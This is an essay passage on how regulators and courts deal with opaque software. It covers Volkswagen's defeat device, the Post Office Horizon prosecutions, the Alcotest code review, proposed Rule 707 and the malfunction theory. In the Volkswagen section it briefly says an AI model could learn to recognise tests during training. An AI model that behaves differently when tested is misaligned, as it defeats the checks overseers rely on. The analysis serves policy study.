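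*In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (Thompson, Carder and colleagues, 2014) describes tests of three diesel cars. The team rented two, borrowed the third from a private owner, and fitted them with portable instruments. They drove all three in and around Californian cities and took one to Seattle and back. California's regulator also tested two of the cars on rollers in its laboratory.

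| Car | NOx control | On rollers | On the road |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Trap | About half the limit | 15 to 35 times the limit |
| B | Urea | About 40% of the limit | 5 to 20 times the limit |
| C | Urea | Not tested | At or below the limit, except about 10 times on hills |

The report did not name the cars, but WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015) later identified cars A and B as Volkswagens. Car A emitted roughly 30 to 70 times as much NOx per mile on the road as on the rollers.

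The researchers had dealt with most of the innocent explanations. None of the cars showed a fault code. The team had checked the portable instruments against the laboratory's, and had run cars A and B on fuel from the same batch in the laboratory and on the road. The road tests started with a warm engine, which should have lowered the NOx readings, since emissions are usually highest just after a cold start. Car C showed that a diesel could stay within the limit on most roads. But Thompson and colleagues did not accuse anyone of cheating, and warned that three cars were too few for general conclusions. Their measurements showed that something was wrong, but not whether it was deliberate or the result of poor design.

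The researchers submitted the report in May 2014. Volkswagen recalled cars that December, but the emissions remained high, and regulators refused to certify its 2016 diesels until the company explained why. On 3 September 2015 its engineers admitted to California's regulator that the cars contained a defeat device. The EPA announced the violation two weeks later.

The US government's complaint in January 2016 covered about 499,000 cars with two-litre engines and 85,000 with three-litre engines, according to Dotson, Cassady and Alexander-Kearns (2016) in *Fixing the Foul Play*. The smaller engines emitted up to 40 times the limit and the larger ones up to nine times. Researchers at MIT and Harvard estimated that the extra pollution would cause 59 early deaths in the United States. In 2017 Volkswagen agreed to pay a $2.8 billion criminal penalty and $1.5 billion to settle civil claims, according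 to the EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*. It had already agreed to a $15.3 billion settlement under which it would buy back or repair the cars, according to the ABA Journal's *Volkswagen agrees to pay $4.3B in penalties in emissions scandal*.

### Passing the test and cutting pollution

After the Volkswagen scandal, Cary Coglianese and Jennifer Nash went back to the truck engines. Their main argument, in *The Law of the Test* (2017), is that a performance standard requires a company to pass a test, while the regulator wants something broader, such as clean air. A company that is free to find a cheap way of cutting pollution is also free to find a cheap way of passing the test. Their summary, *The Challenges of Performance-Based Regulation*, adds that the EPA could readily have anticipated Volkswagen's conduct from the truck engine case.

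The problem can arise without dishonesty or a product programmed to recognise the test. In The Regulatory Review's *On the Pitfalls of Performance Standards*, Coglianese recalls that the first US standard for air bags used crash-test dummies the size of an average man. Manufacturers met it with air bags that put children and smaller adults in greater danger. A surprise inspection would have exposed Volkswagen's software, but it would have revealed the danger of those air bags only if the inspector had also used a smaller dummy.

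A later English case shows how narrowly the law can tie a manufacturer's duty to the test. About 1.6 million people sued diesel manufacturers, and in July 2026 the High Court ruled on sample cars made between 2012 and 2017 (*Pan-NOx Diesel Emissions Group Litigation*, 2026). Both sides agreed that the cars did not have to meet the test's limits outside the test. The court held that it was not enough for the claimants to show that the emissions controls worked less well on the road. They had to prove that a device sensed features of the test and that its purpose was to make the controls work better during it. Leigh Day (2026), a law firm for the claimants, says the judge found prohibited devices in three of the 20 sample vehicles.

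In The Regulatory Review's *What Volkswagen Reveals about the Limits of Performance-Based Regulation*, Coglianese accepts that companies know more about their products than any regulator can, and that a single compulsory design would cost some firms more and might not work well at others. He does not conclude that regulators should abandon performance standards, which can still deliver the same result more cheaply if regulators keep checking after companies start choosing their own designs.

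A design standard for hardware, the obvious alternative to an emissions test, would not have caught Volkswagen. The cars already had nitrogen oxide traps or urea systems, exhaust recirculation and soot filters, and an inspector could have confirmed that every part was there. The software used them less on the road than during tests. To catch this, a design standard would have had to cover the software too, and someone would have had to read the code.

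### Making the test harder to recognise

A week after accusing Volkswagen, the EPA told all car manufacturers that it would add tests designed to find defeat devices. Volkswagen's curves worked only because its engineers knew which test cycles to expect, so one unfamiliar cycle on the same rollers could have exposed them. Before the scandal, a European Commission working group had considered randomly generated laboratory cycles and road tests with portable instruments. The European Union chose road tests, which became compulsory for new models from September 2017.

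Road tests are harder to recognise but also harder to repeat, since hills, traffic and weather affect the result. Regulators therefore allow a margin, and the EU at first let cars emit 2.1 times the laboratory limit on the road. Software might one day recognise road tests too, since an engine computer can detect a heavy load. The instruments, gas bottles and two occupants added at least 300 kilograms to the West Virginia cars.

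Road testing has proved good at finding suspicious cars. The same university laboratory later tested diesels from Fiat Chrysler. Besch, Chalagalla and Carder report in *On-Road and Chassis Dynamometer Testing of Light-duty Diesel Passenger Cars* that 2015 Jeeps emitted four to eight times the NOx limit in town and country driving, and that Ram pickups reached about 25 times the limit on the highway.

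There is less evidence that such checks make vehicles cleaner. According to the Climate and Clean Air Coalition, a study of several countries found that diesel cars on the road emitted 2.3 times the limit on average and heavy trucks 1.45 times. This is consistent with checks on trucks having helped, but trucks and cars differ in many other ways, and heavy vehicles still caused most of the estimated 1,100 US deaths from excess diesel NOx in 2015. The California Energy Commission's 2023 report *In-Use Emissions Testing and Activity Profiles for On-Road Heavy-Duty Vehicles* notes that trucks can still emit more than their design levels.

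In Europe, the ICCT's *Reassessment of Excess NOx* reviewed 1,400 government tests under controlled conditions. Emissions were suspiciously high in 85 per cent of tests on cars approved under the older Euro 5 rules, and in 77 per cent of tests on Euro 6 cars approved before road testing began. These figures strongly support introducing road tests, but they cannot show whether road testing worked.

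The ICCT considers a prohibited device almost certain where emissions are extreme, and it found extreme emissions in 40 to 75 per cent of tests and vehicle averages. The High Court was much more cautious. Engineers may reduce exhaust recirculation in cold weather, for instance, and argue that this protects the engine. A high reading on the road does not show whether the software was responding to the weather or to the test. Leigh Day says the ruling makes British law very different from that of much of Europe, so the same measurements may lead to different verdicts in different countries. Clifford Chance's *"Dieselgate" Group Litigation* (2026) reports that Mercedes-Benz and Stellantis, which owns Peugeot and Citroën, were considering appeals on the few findings against them.

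### Disclosure and punishment

Companies already had to disclose such software before the Volkswagen scandal, as Oge pointed out in 1998. The duty did not stop Volkswagen, because a company willing to cheat on a test is also willing to leave the software off a form, but it made the cheating easier to punish. Prosecutors could show that Volkswagen had concealed facts it had to disclose, and the company pleaded guilty to conspiracy, obstruction of justice and importing cars using false statements, as the Justice Department announced. It also had to accept an independent monitor for at least three years. IAV, an engineering company that helped design the software, agreed to pay $35 million, according to the Justice Department's *United States v. Volkswagen*.

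Earlier penalties had not deterred everyone. The government had settled with General Motors in 1995, and with Honda, Ford and the truck engine makers in 1998, yet Volkswagen turned to the same kind of software eight years later. The truck engine makers' civil penalty came to about $64 per engine, while Volkswagen's criminal and civil penalties came to roughly $7,300 per car, not counting the cost of buying cars back. The larger penalty should be a stronger deterrent, but a drop in cases would not prove that it is, because well-hidden cheating would also produce few cases.

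### What reading the code would have found

The distance curves first appear in a version of the software from May 2007, and the EPA's list of affected cars begins with the 2009 model year. Before any of those cars went on sale, an expert who had read the documentation could have asked why engine software needed curves for the distance a car travels during an official emissions test. The obstacle was secrecy, Chesterman's first kind of opacity, rather than complexity. Bosch and Volkswagen had the documents, and regulators could have demanded them.

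But code is much easier to find when you know what it looks like. A modern luxury car can contain 100 million lines of code, and the name "acoustic condition" would not attract attention. Contag's team built a program that searches for code comparing time and distance with a pair of curves. It flagged 406 of 926 engine programs, and the team estimates that it is at least a hundred times faster than testing cars on rollers. They acknowledge that a manufacturer could evade it by tracking speed or engine force instead.

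The Fiat 500X used an even simpler method, a timer. Its software cleared the NOx trap less often once the engine had been running for 26 minutes and 40 seconds, longer than the European test lasts. The researchers' program was not designed to look for timers, so they found this one by hand, after a German environmental group had alleged that the car exceeded the limits. A week before the allegation, Fiat Chrysler had denied that its diesels could detect a laboratory test.

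Finding the code does not establish how it affects the exhaust. The switch could affect exhaust recirculation in at least 268 of the 406 flagged programs, and the settings actually changed it in 247 of those. Some versions for the Amarok pickup had the test curves turned off. The High Court also found that analysis on paper would usually be insufficient without test data, and that test data were hard to interpret. Testing and code analysis work best together, because investigators can use road measurements to decide which cars to investigate and the code to explain the readings.

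### Why prosecutors could prove intent

Like the evidence that convicted the futures trader Michael Coscia, Volkswagen's software contained a written rule with no innocent explanation. There may be good reasons for an engine to respond to temperature or air pressure, but not for its software to contain a table of the distances in an American emissions test. Volkswagen added a check on the steering wheel while regulators were asking questions, which made it even less plausible that the software's behaviour was accidental.

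Prosecutors also had witnesses. James Liang, an engineer in Volkswagen's diesel department, pleaded guilty and admitted that he and his colleagues had planned the software once they realised the engine could not meet the standards. paNOW's *6 VW employees indicted in emissions scandal; VW fined $4.3B* reports that at least 40 employees were allegedly involved in destroying evidence. Civil regulators did not need this evidence, because the US definition of a defeat device depends on its effect on emissions controls, but the criminal charges required proof that people had known what they were doing.

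The evidence was this good because engineers had written the rule by hand, whereas an AI model could learn to recognise tests during training without anyone writing one. The truck engine makers would have been harder to prosecute, even though people had programmed those engines too, because switching to a fuel-saving mode at a steady speed has an obvious commercial purpose besides evading the test. To prove intent, the government would have needed documents or witnesses showing that the engineers chose the switching point with the 20-minute test in mind.

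## Computer evidence: the Post Office Horizon system and a breath tester

US regulators could have demanded Volkswagen's engine code years before the scandal, but they relied on the emissions test. Courts have a similar choice when a program's output is evidence. They can presume the program works and leave the other side to prove otherwise, or order somebody to examine it. English courts presumed the Post Office's accounting software worked, and convicted hundreds of innocent people. The New Jersey Supreme Court had outside firms read the code of a breath tester.

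### How Horizon produced a shortfall

Sub-postmasters run most British post offices. They are self-employed, work under contract to the Post Office and often keep a shop on the same premises. From 1999 the Post Office equipped their branches with Horizon, a computer system from a company that later became part of Fujitsu. Horizon recorded every transaction and calculated how much cash and stock the branch should hold, as the barristers' chambers 2 Hare Court (2021) explain. The sub-postmaster then counted what was there:

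shortfall = cash and stock according to Horizon − cash and stock in the branch

A branch has a shortfall when it holds less cash than Horizon has recorded. Theft can cause one by reducing the cash in the branch, and a typing mistake or software fault can cause one by increasing the recorded amount. The shortfall looks the same in each case, so it cannot show by itself whether anyone stole anything. In 2015, for example, a screen at a branch in Dalmellington, Scotland, failed to close after someone recorded a delivery of £8,000 in cash. The person kept pressing the key, Horizon recorded four deliveries, and the branch appeared to be £24,000 short.

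The Post Office treated a shortfall as the sub-postmaster's debt. Sub-postmasters could not trade into the next accounting period unless they declared that the accounts balanced or agreed to make up the difference. Some paid out of their savings. Others, hoping the error would correct itself, declared cash they did not have, which exposed them to a charge of false accounting even if no money had been missing.

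### How English law came to presume that computers work

Until 2000, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 kept a computer document out of court unless the party relying on it could show that the computer had been "operating properly", or that any malfunction had not affected the document. The Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) gives the section's wording and the history of its repeal. In 1997 the Law Commission, which advises the government on law reform, recommended abolishing the section without a replacement. Courts would then presume, under an older rule, that "mechanical instruments" were in order unless there was evidence to the contrary. The Institute of Advanced Legal Studies' *Recommendations for the probity of computer evidence* (2020) notes that the Commission meant "mechanical instruments" to include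 computers.

The Commission favoured repeal because computer systems were growing more complicated, and someone who received a printout from another organisation's computer might know nothing about how that computer worked. It also relied on the legal scholar Colin Tapper, who had written that most computer errors were either immediately detectable or came from mistakes in data entry. Computer Weekly, the trade magazine that first exposed the Horizon scandal, reports that the Post Office supported the change. Parliament passed the repeal in 1999.

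Tapper's claim is doubtful for software of any size. A speedometer that reads ten miles an hour too high usually does so on every journey, and the driver eventually notices. A software fault can have no effect until an unusual sequence of events triggers it, as the repeated key presses did at Dalmellington. Millions of correct transactions are therefore weak evidence that a disputed one is correct.

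Section 69 might not have protected the sub-postmasters. In 1993 the House of Lords let a store detective vouch for a shop's till records because she knew how the tills operated, and Lord Griffiths thought courts would very rarely need an expert. A Post Office employee could probably have met the same standard. But the section did require the prosecution to produce someone who would say the computer was working, and the defence could question that person.

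### Why defendants could not rebut the presumption

A defendant can, in principle, overturn the presumption. Once there is evidence that the software may have been faulty, the prosecution must prove that it was working properly. The Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age* counts over 700 Horizon convictions, while *Technology in disputes* (2025), by the international law firm Mayer Brown, counts more than 900 between 1999 and 2015. The larger total includes cases that other prosecutors brought. English law lets organisations bring their own prosecutions, so the Post Office was often the supposed victim, the investigator and the prosecutor. It also controlled access to most of the evidence about Horizon.

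To rebut the presumption, a defendant had to point to a specific fault, but the records of faults belonged to Fujitsu and the Post Office. Courts were reluctant to order a search of those records unless the defendant could say what it would find. Helpline staff often told sub-postmasters who called that nobody else was having problems. Many sub-postmasters pleaded guilty. Jo Hamilton, who ran a village shop and post office in Hampshire, admitted false accounting in exchange for the Post Office dropping a theft charge that might have sent her to prison.

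Seema Misra, a sub-postmaster in Surrey, went on trial in 2010 after denying that she had stolen about £74,000. She was one of the few defendants to have their own computer expert. Her expert could suggest ways Horizon might have gone wrong but lacked the records to show that any of them had happened. Gareth Jenkins, an engineer at Fujitsu, gave evidence for the prosecution. By then, Fujitsu and Post Office staff had discussed a bug that caused mismatches in the accounts of about 60 branches, and notes of the discussion included a warning that it might affect legal cases in progress. A Post Office lawyer received a report on the bug days before the trial, but Misra's lawyers did not. The jury convicted Misra, who was pregnant when the judge sentenced her to 15 months in prison.

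### The error logs in *Bates v Post Office*

Computer Weekly published the stories of seven sub-postmasters in 2009. Alan Bates, who had lost his branch in Wales after refusing to accept Horizon's figures, brought others together, and 555 sub-postmasters eventually sued the Post Office. The judge, Mr Justice Fraser, devoted one of the trials to Horizon itself. The case summary on the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry website lists the questions he had to decide, including whether bugs could cause shortfalls, whether the system was "robust", and whether Fujitsu could access branch accounts remotely.

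The claimants' expert, Jason Coyne, worked from Fujitsu's own records. The most important was the Known Error Log, in which support staff described problems and how to deal with them. The Post Office had resisted handing it over, at first dismissing it as irrelevant. Fujitsu also had more than 200,000 tickets recording individual incidents. By comparing log entries with tickets, Coyne could show that a fault had occurred, which branches it had affected and how long it had gone uncorrected. The High Court's *Summary of Bugs, Errors, Defects* (2019) lists the faults year by year, starting with the mismatch bug that Misra's lawyers had not known about.

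The Post Office's case depended on the claim that only the sub-postmaster could change a branch's accounts, and for years it had denied that anyone else could do so remotely. Richard Roll, a former Fujitsu support engineer, testified that he and his colleagues had regularly changed accounts this way, and the Post Office's own witnesses had to correct their earlier statements. The judge found that Fujitsu staff could insert, alter and delete transactions without the sub-postmaster knowing.

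The Post Office's expert, Robert Worden, argued partly from statistics. Horizon had produced about three million sets of monthly branch accounts, and he calculated that known bugs could have affected only a tiny share of them. Fraser rejected the calculation because of its assumptions. Even with sound assumptions, it would have been a poor guide to guilt, because the accounts that reach a courtroom are the ones with unexplained shortfalls, and errors are far more common among them than among accounts in general. Suppose 12,000 branches each produce monthly accounts for ten years, and Horizon wrongly shows a shortfall in one set in 10,000. That is 144 false shortfalls in 1.44 million accounts. The Post Office prosecuted about 44 people a year, or 440 in ten years. If every false shortfall led to a prosecution, they would account for about a third of the defendants, even though Horizon was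 right 99.99 per cent of the time. Most would not lead to one, so the share would be smaller.

In the High Court (2019) judgment, Fraser held that the version of Horizon in use until 2010 was not remotely robust. The next version had fewer faults but was still questionable, and he accepted that the one in use from 2017 was much better. He compared the Post Office's denials to "the 21st century equivalent of maintaining that the earth is flat". Days earlier, the Post Office had settled the case for £58 million, most of which went on the claimants' legal costs. It had spent more than £100 million of public money resisting the sub-postmasters, according to Computer Weekly's *Former Post Office legal boss referred to disciplinary council*.

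### After the judgment

The findings in *Bates* gave convicted sub-postmasters the evidence they had lacked. In April 2021 the Court of Appeal quashed 39 of the 42 convictions that an official review body had referred to it. *Hamilton & Others v Post Office Ltd* (2021) held that a fair trial had been impossible because the case depended on Horizon's reliability, and that the prosecutions were also an affront to the public conscience. The judges learned that in 2013 a barrister, Simon Clarke, had warned the Post Office that Jenkins had failed to disclose bugs he knew about. The Post Office then stopped most of its prosecutions but did not tell the people it had already convicted.

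In the three appeals that failed, the judges concluded that the prosecution had not depended on Horizon, because other evidence supported the charges. A court that cannot examine a program can still ask for evidence that does not come from it, such as money in a defendant's bank account. In many of the other cases, the only evidence that cash was missing was Horizon's own figure.

Most of the remaining convictions stood until a television drama about Bates caused a public outcry in January 2024. Parliament then passed a law quashing them, which it had never done on this scale. In July 2025, the first volume of the public inquiry's report found a real possibility that 13 people had killed themselves because of Horizon. Police were still investigating in 2026. A civil court was the first overseer to find the fault, about 20 years after the system was introduced, and it did so only because victims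 and journalists had persisted.

In January 2025 the government asked for views on whether to change the presumption. In its announcement, *Use of computer evidence in court to be interrogated* (Ministry of Justice, 2025), it blamed the convictions on deliberate failures to investigate and disclose evidence. It conceded that no rule of evidence can stop a party from misleading a court, and warned that requiring proof for every device could slow down prosecutions. But changing the presumption would put more of the burden on whoever supplies the evidence. Hamilton told Computer Weekly that the prosecution should have to prove that the computer was working. Recommendations published by IALS favour a middle course, in which the party relying on a system first discloses its known faults and how it manages them. This would have helped Misra more than section 69, because it requires disclosure of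 the records her expert needed.

Responses were due by April 2025. The ministry said it would publish a summary "in due course", and that statement was still on its page after Keir Starmer's government ended in 2026. The presumption remains in force.

The ministry would apply any reform to evidence that software generates, such as Horizon's accounts, and exempt evidence that a device merely records, including breathalyser readings. But a breath tester does a lot of calculation to produce a reading, as a court in New Jersey had already shown.

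### State v. Chun: reading the breath tester's code

In New Jersey, a driver with a blood alcohol level of 0.08 per cent or more is guilty of drunk driving whether or not the alcohol affected the driving. When the state introduced a new breath tester, the Alcotest 7110, defence lawyers for 20 drivers challenged it. The machine measures breath alcohol in two ways, with infrared light and with a fuel cell that produces a current when alcohol reacts inside it. A driver normally blows twice, which gives four readings, and the machine reports the lowest.

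The New Jersey Supreme Court appointed a retired judge, Michael Patrick King, to hear the evidence. After months of testimony he reported in early 2007 that the machine was reliable enough to use, subject to conditions. The defendants still wanted to see the source code, which Draeger, the manufacturer, had refused to release on the usual terms because it was a trade secret. The Supreme Court arranged for two outside firms to examine it, Base One Technologies for the defendants and SysTest Labs for Draeger.

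The two firms read the same code and disagreed about its quality. Base One ran a standard program that searches code for suspicious constructions and reported more than 19,000 potential errors. It also criticised the software for ignoring malfunctions unless they happened many times in a row. SysTest found that the code did what it was supposed to do, and King regarded most of Base One's complaints as matters of style that did not affect the results.

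After reading the code, Base One criticised how the software averaged a series of readings. It reported that the software averaged the first two, then averaged that result with the third, and so on. If four readings are 0.068, 0.076, 0.080 and 0.086, their ordinary average is 0.0775, which is below the legal limit. The software's method gives 0.081, which is above it, because the last reading counts for half of the result. There may be a good reason to favour late readings, since air from deep in the lungs reflects blood alcohol better than the first part of a breath. But a technician who checks the machine with a sample of constant strength will not notice the method, because both methods give the same average when all the readings are equal.

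The reviewers also found an undisputed error. If the first two breaths gave inconsistent results, the machine required a third. The programmers had set aside too little memory for the extra data, so the final figure could be wrong. King had already heard months of evidence about the machine without learning of this. Like many of Horizon's errors, it occurred only after an unusual sequence of events, and few ordinary tests would have triggered it.

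In March 2008 the court ruled unanimously that the Alcotest was scientifically reliable, but it set conditions. The state had to have the memory error corrected, and until then prosecutors had to recalculate the result by hand for any test that included a third breath. Readings had to agree more closely than the software had required. Technicians had to recalibrate each machine every six months instead of once a year, because the fuel cells deteriorate. Women over 60 often cannot blow the 1.5 litres the machine required, so the court lowered their minimum to 1.2. Prosecutors had to give each defendant the latest calibration documents, and the state had to keep test data in a central database that defence lawyers could use.

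Ten years later the same court threw out more than 20,000 breath tests because a state police sergeant who calibrated the machines had skipped the step of checking the test solution's temperature with a thermometer traceable to national standards. The fault was in how a person used the machines, so reading their code could not have exposed it. The calibration records helped the state identify the affected tests.

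Owners of forensic software have since argued that reviewing code takes too long. In *State v. Pickett*, a murder case, the creator of TrueAllele, which interprets mixed DNA samples, said that reviewing its 170,000 lines at ten lines an hour would take eight and a half years. A New Jersey appeals court ordered access anyway in 2021, under conditions that protected trade secrets. Reviewers rarely need to read every line with equal care. In a federal case in New York, a defence expert found that the city laboratory's DNA program contained a function that left out some of the data. The laboratory had not disclosed this function.

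### The American test for expert evidence

New Jersey judged the Alcotest by a 1923 rule that scientists must generally accept a technique. The US Supreme Court had dropped that rule for federal courts in 1993 in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals*, a case about whether a drug for morning sickness had caused birth defects. The Court told trial judges to decide for themselves whether an expert's method was reliable. It suggested they consider whether the method can be tested and has been, whether other scientists have reviewed it, what its error rate is, and whether any standards control its use. General acceptance still counts under *Daubert*, but a new method can be admissible without it.

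Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence now requires the party offering an expert to show that, more likely than not, the testimony will help the jury, rests on sufficient facts or data, comes from reliable principles and methods, and applies them reliably to the case. The last requirement matters because a method with a low overall error rate can still be unreliable in a particular case, as when someone uses a DNA program on a mixture from more people than the program was designed to handle.

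Judges apply Rule 702 to an expert who relies on a program. It is less clear what they should do when a party offers the output without an expert. For example, the party might call a police officer who ran a face through a recognition system but does not know how the system works. Under the ordinary rules, the party would have to show that the output is relevant and that it is authentic, meaning it is what the party says it is. Neither requirement is as demanding as Rule 702.

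### Proposed Rule 707

The committee of judges, lawyers and academics that drafts the federal evidence rules proposed Rule 707 to close this gap. The version published for comment in August 2025 would have applied Rule 702's four requirements to "machine-generated" evidence that would count as expert testimony if it came from a human witness, but it exempted simple scientific instruments. The committee's example, according to the legal news site National Law Review, was an AI report in a malpractice case concluding that a doctor had missed a diagnosis.

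The US Justice Department cast the only vote against publishing the draft. According to Law360, the department told the committee in a letter that the rule "would serve little purpose" because existing rules covered the evidence. Civil and criminal litigators replied that judges were accepting AI evidence at face value. The American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association also thought the problem already existed, especially in criminal cases.

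Another critic, the Washington Legal Foundation, warned in *In re Proposed Rule of Evidence 707* (2026) that the rule would let in more unreliable evidence by allowing machine conclusions without an expert. Andrea Roth, a law professor at the University of California, Berkeley, answered that "the status quo already allows this". She is right, but a rule that describes the practice may encourage more people to use it. Lawyers for Civil Justice, a coalition of large law firms and corporations, asked how anyone could test the evidence at trial with no expert to cross-examine.

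A poor litigant may be unable to hire an expert to get evidence admitted, or to challenge evidence admitted through the other side's expert. Makers of forensic tools may also refuse to disclose their methods. The National Law Review's *Ai Forensic Tools* (2026) points out that courts might then exclude accurate results because the vendor keeps its validation studies secret. Horizon suggests that wrongly excluding evidence would often be a better mistake than wrongly admitting it, at least in criminal cases, because the party that wants to use the evidence can choose a vendor that will disclose.

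Most commenters thought "machine-generated" was too broad. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) complained that, taken literally, it would cover a computer printout. But a printout was the main evidence against many sub-postmasters. Even the broad wording might not have covered Horizon, since a court could treat a branch's accounts as ordinary business records rather than as conclusions that need an expert.

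In May 2026 the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules rewrote the rule. According to its report (2026), the new draft covers "artificial intelligence", drops the exemption for simple instruments and requires advance notice to the other side. It ordinarily requires an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence, though a court could accept other proof in exceptional circumstances. The committee did not ask to publish this version, and in June the committee above it sent the rule back for revision and further study.

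AI has been hard to define. At a meeting in Boston on 15 October, panels of experts struggled to separate AI-generated conclusions from "ordinary uses of software", according to the law firm Baker Botts' *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (2026). On 3 November, Overley's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* (2026) reported that officials were "inching toward mothballing" the rulemaking project. Even if they revive it, Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated in May that no version could take effect for more than three years. Until then, judges have to work with the existing rules.

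### When there is no code to read

Reviewers of the Alcotest could find the few lines of code that reserved too little memory, work out when those lines would cause an error and tell the programmers what to change. They didn't have to wait for a driver to give a third breath, because they could tell from the code what would happen in a case nobody had yet seen. If a court ordered the same review of a neural network, the reviewers would receive mostly numbers produced by training, and there would be no written rules for them to check for mistakes.

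The difference is easy to exaggerate. Reading the code did not make the two firms agree about the Alcotest, and much of the evidence against Horizon came from records of what it had done. Courts can order such records for a neural network too, including complaints, known failures, corrections and version changes. An expert can also experiment on a saved copy of the network, as Bathaee suggested. The lesson of *Bates* therefore applies to AI more easily than the lesson of *Chun*.

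*Probable Futures submission in response to call for evidence*, which British academics sent to the Ministry of Justice in 2025, argues that both section 69 and the presumption are outdated for machine learning. Asking whether a computer was "operating properly" makes sense if there is a correct answer it should have produced. A face recognition program that gives a 90 per cent match to the wrong person may be working as designed. The defence would then have no malfunction to find, and the court needs to know how often such matches are wrong.

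Under the American committee's draft note, if nobody can explain how an AI system reached a result, a court should in most cases find that the method has not been shown to be reliable. The party offering the evidence may overcome this by having an expert describe how the system was trained and prove, for example with validation studies, that it has a low error rate. The FDA treats drugs with unknown mechanisms in much the same way. The note would also have judges consider whether the testers were independent of the developer, whether the other side had access to the system, and whether the tests took place in circumstances "sufficiently similar to the case at hand".

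The last of these is the hardest to satisfy. Horizon would have passed a test of its average error rate, because it handled most transactions correctly. A tester would have had to think of pressing the key again after the screen failed to close to find the Dalmellington fault.

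## Cars and chatbots: when a court may infer a defect nobody has found

English courts presumed that Horizon worked and left defendants to prove that it did not. American courts, by contrast, sometimes let an injured person win by proving what a product did, without explaining why. Lawyers call this the malfunction theory. Suppose a new kettle bursts into flames the first time its owner switches it on, and the fire destroys it. No expert can say which part failed, but a jury may still conclude that the manufacturer sold a defective kettle.

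Someone who sues a manufacturer in the United States usually has to identify a specific defect. A manufacturing defect is a departure from the product's intended design, such as a hairline crack in one bottle out of thousands. Liability for these defects is strict, so the manufacturer is liable even if it took every possible care. A design defect affects every unit, and the injured person often has to show that a reasonable alternative design would have been safer. A company can also be liable for failing to warn of a danger.

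### From a flour barrel to an exploding bottle

The malfunction theory grew out of an English case about carelessness. In *Byrne v Boadle* (1863), a barrel of flour fell from an upper window of Boadle's warehouse and hit Byrne as he walked past. None of the witnesses could say why it fell, and the trial judge ruled that Byrne had no evidence of negligence. The Court of Exchequer disagreed. Chief Baron Pollock thought it "preposterous" to make an injured passer-by call witnesses from the warehouse. Barrels do not usually fall out of windows if people handle them carefully, and Boadle was in the best position to offer an innocent explanation. Lawyers call this rule *res ipsa loquitur*, Latin for "the thing speaks for itself".

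American judges faced a similar problem with mass-produced goods. The law professor Catherine Sharkey (2024), in *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, recalls Justice Roger Traynor's observation that manufacturing processes are often valuable secrets, which the public can neither see nor understand. A customer hurt by an exploding soft-drink bottle could hardly prove what had gone wrong on the assembly line, and strict liability was from the beginning partly a response to that difficulty.

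In 1998 the American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and academics, included the malfunction theory in its *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability*, a summary of the law that courts may choose to adopt. Under section 3, a jury may infer that a defect caused the harm and already existed when the product was sold, "without proof of a specific defect", if the incident:

- was of a kind that ordinarily occurs as a result of product defect, and
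- was not, in the particular case, solely the result of other causes.

The kettle meets both conditions. Kettles do not ordinarily catch fire unless something is wrong with them, and nobody had time to damage or repair this one. The jury may still refuse to infer a defect, just as jurors may refuse to infer intent from the consequences of an act.

Under the theory, a jury must infer more than in Byrne. Boadle's barrel was still in his warehouse when it fell, but a product has usually left the manufacturer's control long before it hurts anyone. The jury therefore has to infer both that a defect caused the accident and that the defect existed when the product was sold. Plaintiffs support these inferences with circumstantial evidence, such as the product's age, similar accidents, and expert testimony that rules out other causes.

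### An airbag and a silent module

In September 2016 Millentine Coates was driving a 2002 Ford Explorer in the US Virgin Islands when, by her account, the airbags went off for no reason. They hit her, smoke filled the car, and she swerved across the road into a hillside. The Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, decided *Coates v. Ford Motor Company* on 31 August 2026, and its judgment depended on what her experts had done with the car after the crash.

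A small computer, the restraint control module, determined when the airbags fired. Ford had programmed it to store data whenever an airbag deployed or the car's forward speed changed suddenly. Both had happened, but when each side's experts downloaded the module's data together, they found no record of either, and nobody could explain why. Coates argued that a working module would have recorded an ordinary crash, so the missing data showed that the module had malfunctioned and fired the airbags itself.

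The missing data suggest that the module was faulty. But her expert conceded that firing the airbags and recording the event were independent functions, and a module that cannot record may still fire the airbags only when it should. The download also contained old fault codes, some from the circuits that fire the airbags. The expert found the codes "very suspicious" but could not say what they meant, when the module had stored them, or whether any of the faults had set off the airbags.

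He proposed taking the module apart to find out. He also suggested finding the car's front crash sensor, which the experts had been unable to locate, because under some conditions such sensors can send the module false signals. Nobody did either, and on appeal Coates's lawyers did not explain why.

The appeals court upheld a ruling for Ford that was made without a trial, on two grounds. One was that the malfunction theory is unavailable if the plaintiff can still inspect the product. The judges said the theory is meant for people who have lost their best evidence through no fault of their own. They contrasted Coates with another Virgin Islands driver, whose mechanic had thrown away the airbag system before anyone could examine it. Coates argued that the module's failure to record anything was the "functional equivalent of destruction". The judges answered that the module, the rest of the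 airbag system and the car all still existed, so she was "theoretically capable" of proving a specific defect.

The court held that even if the theory had applied, Coates had too little evidence that the car was defective when Ford sold it. The car was 14 years old, had belonged to three owners and had covered more than 93,000 miles. Accidents in 2003 and 2015 had damaged its front, and mechanics had replaced its engine and repaired its wiring. The judges could find no case in which a plaintiff had reached a jury on this theory with a car of comparable history. They contrasted Coates's case with one that a jury was allowed to decide, in which the steering failed on a month-old car that had travelled 143 miles.

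The point about age is convincing because it bears directly on the condition that other causes must not explain the accident. The ruling on inspection is more debatable. Section 3 does not require the product to be missing. Only the official comments mention loss or destruction, as the usual reason why direct evidence is unavailable. The Third Circuit acknowledged that American courts are split. Courts in Arkansas, Illinois and Pennsylvania have applied the theory to products that survived, though usually without discussing the point, while courts in Connecticut and Nebraska have criticised doing so. The ruling is also only a federal court's prediction of how the Virgin Islands' supreme court would decide.

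The judges' reasoning is narrower than their rule. They objected that Coates was asking the jury to fill a gap she might have filled herself by taking the module apart. That objection is fair when a plaintiff has skipped an inspection. It is much weaker when a plaintiff has carried out every inspection and found nothing, but the rule as stated would block that plaintiff's claim too.

### Toyota and the limits of reading code

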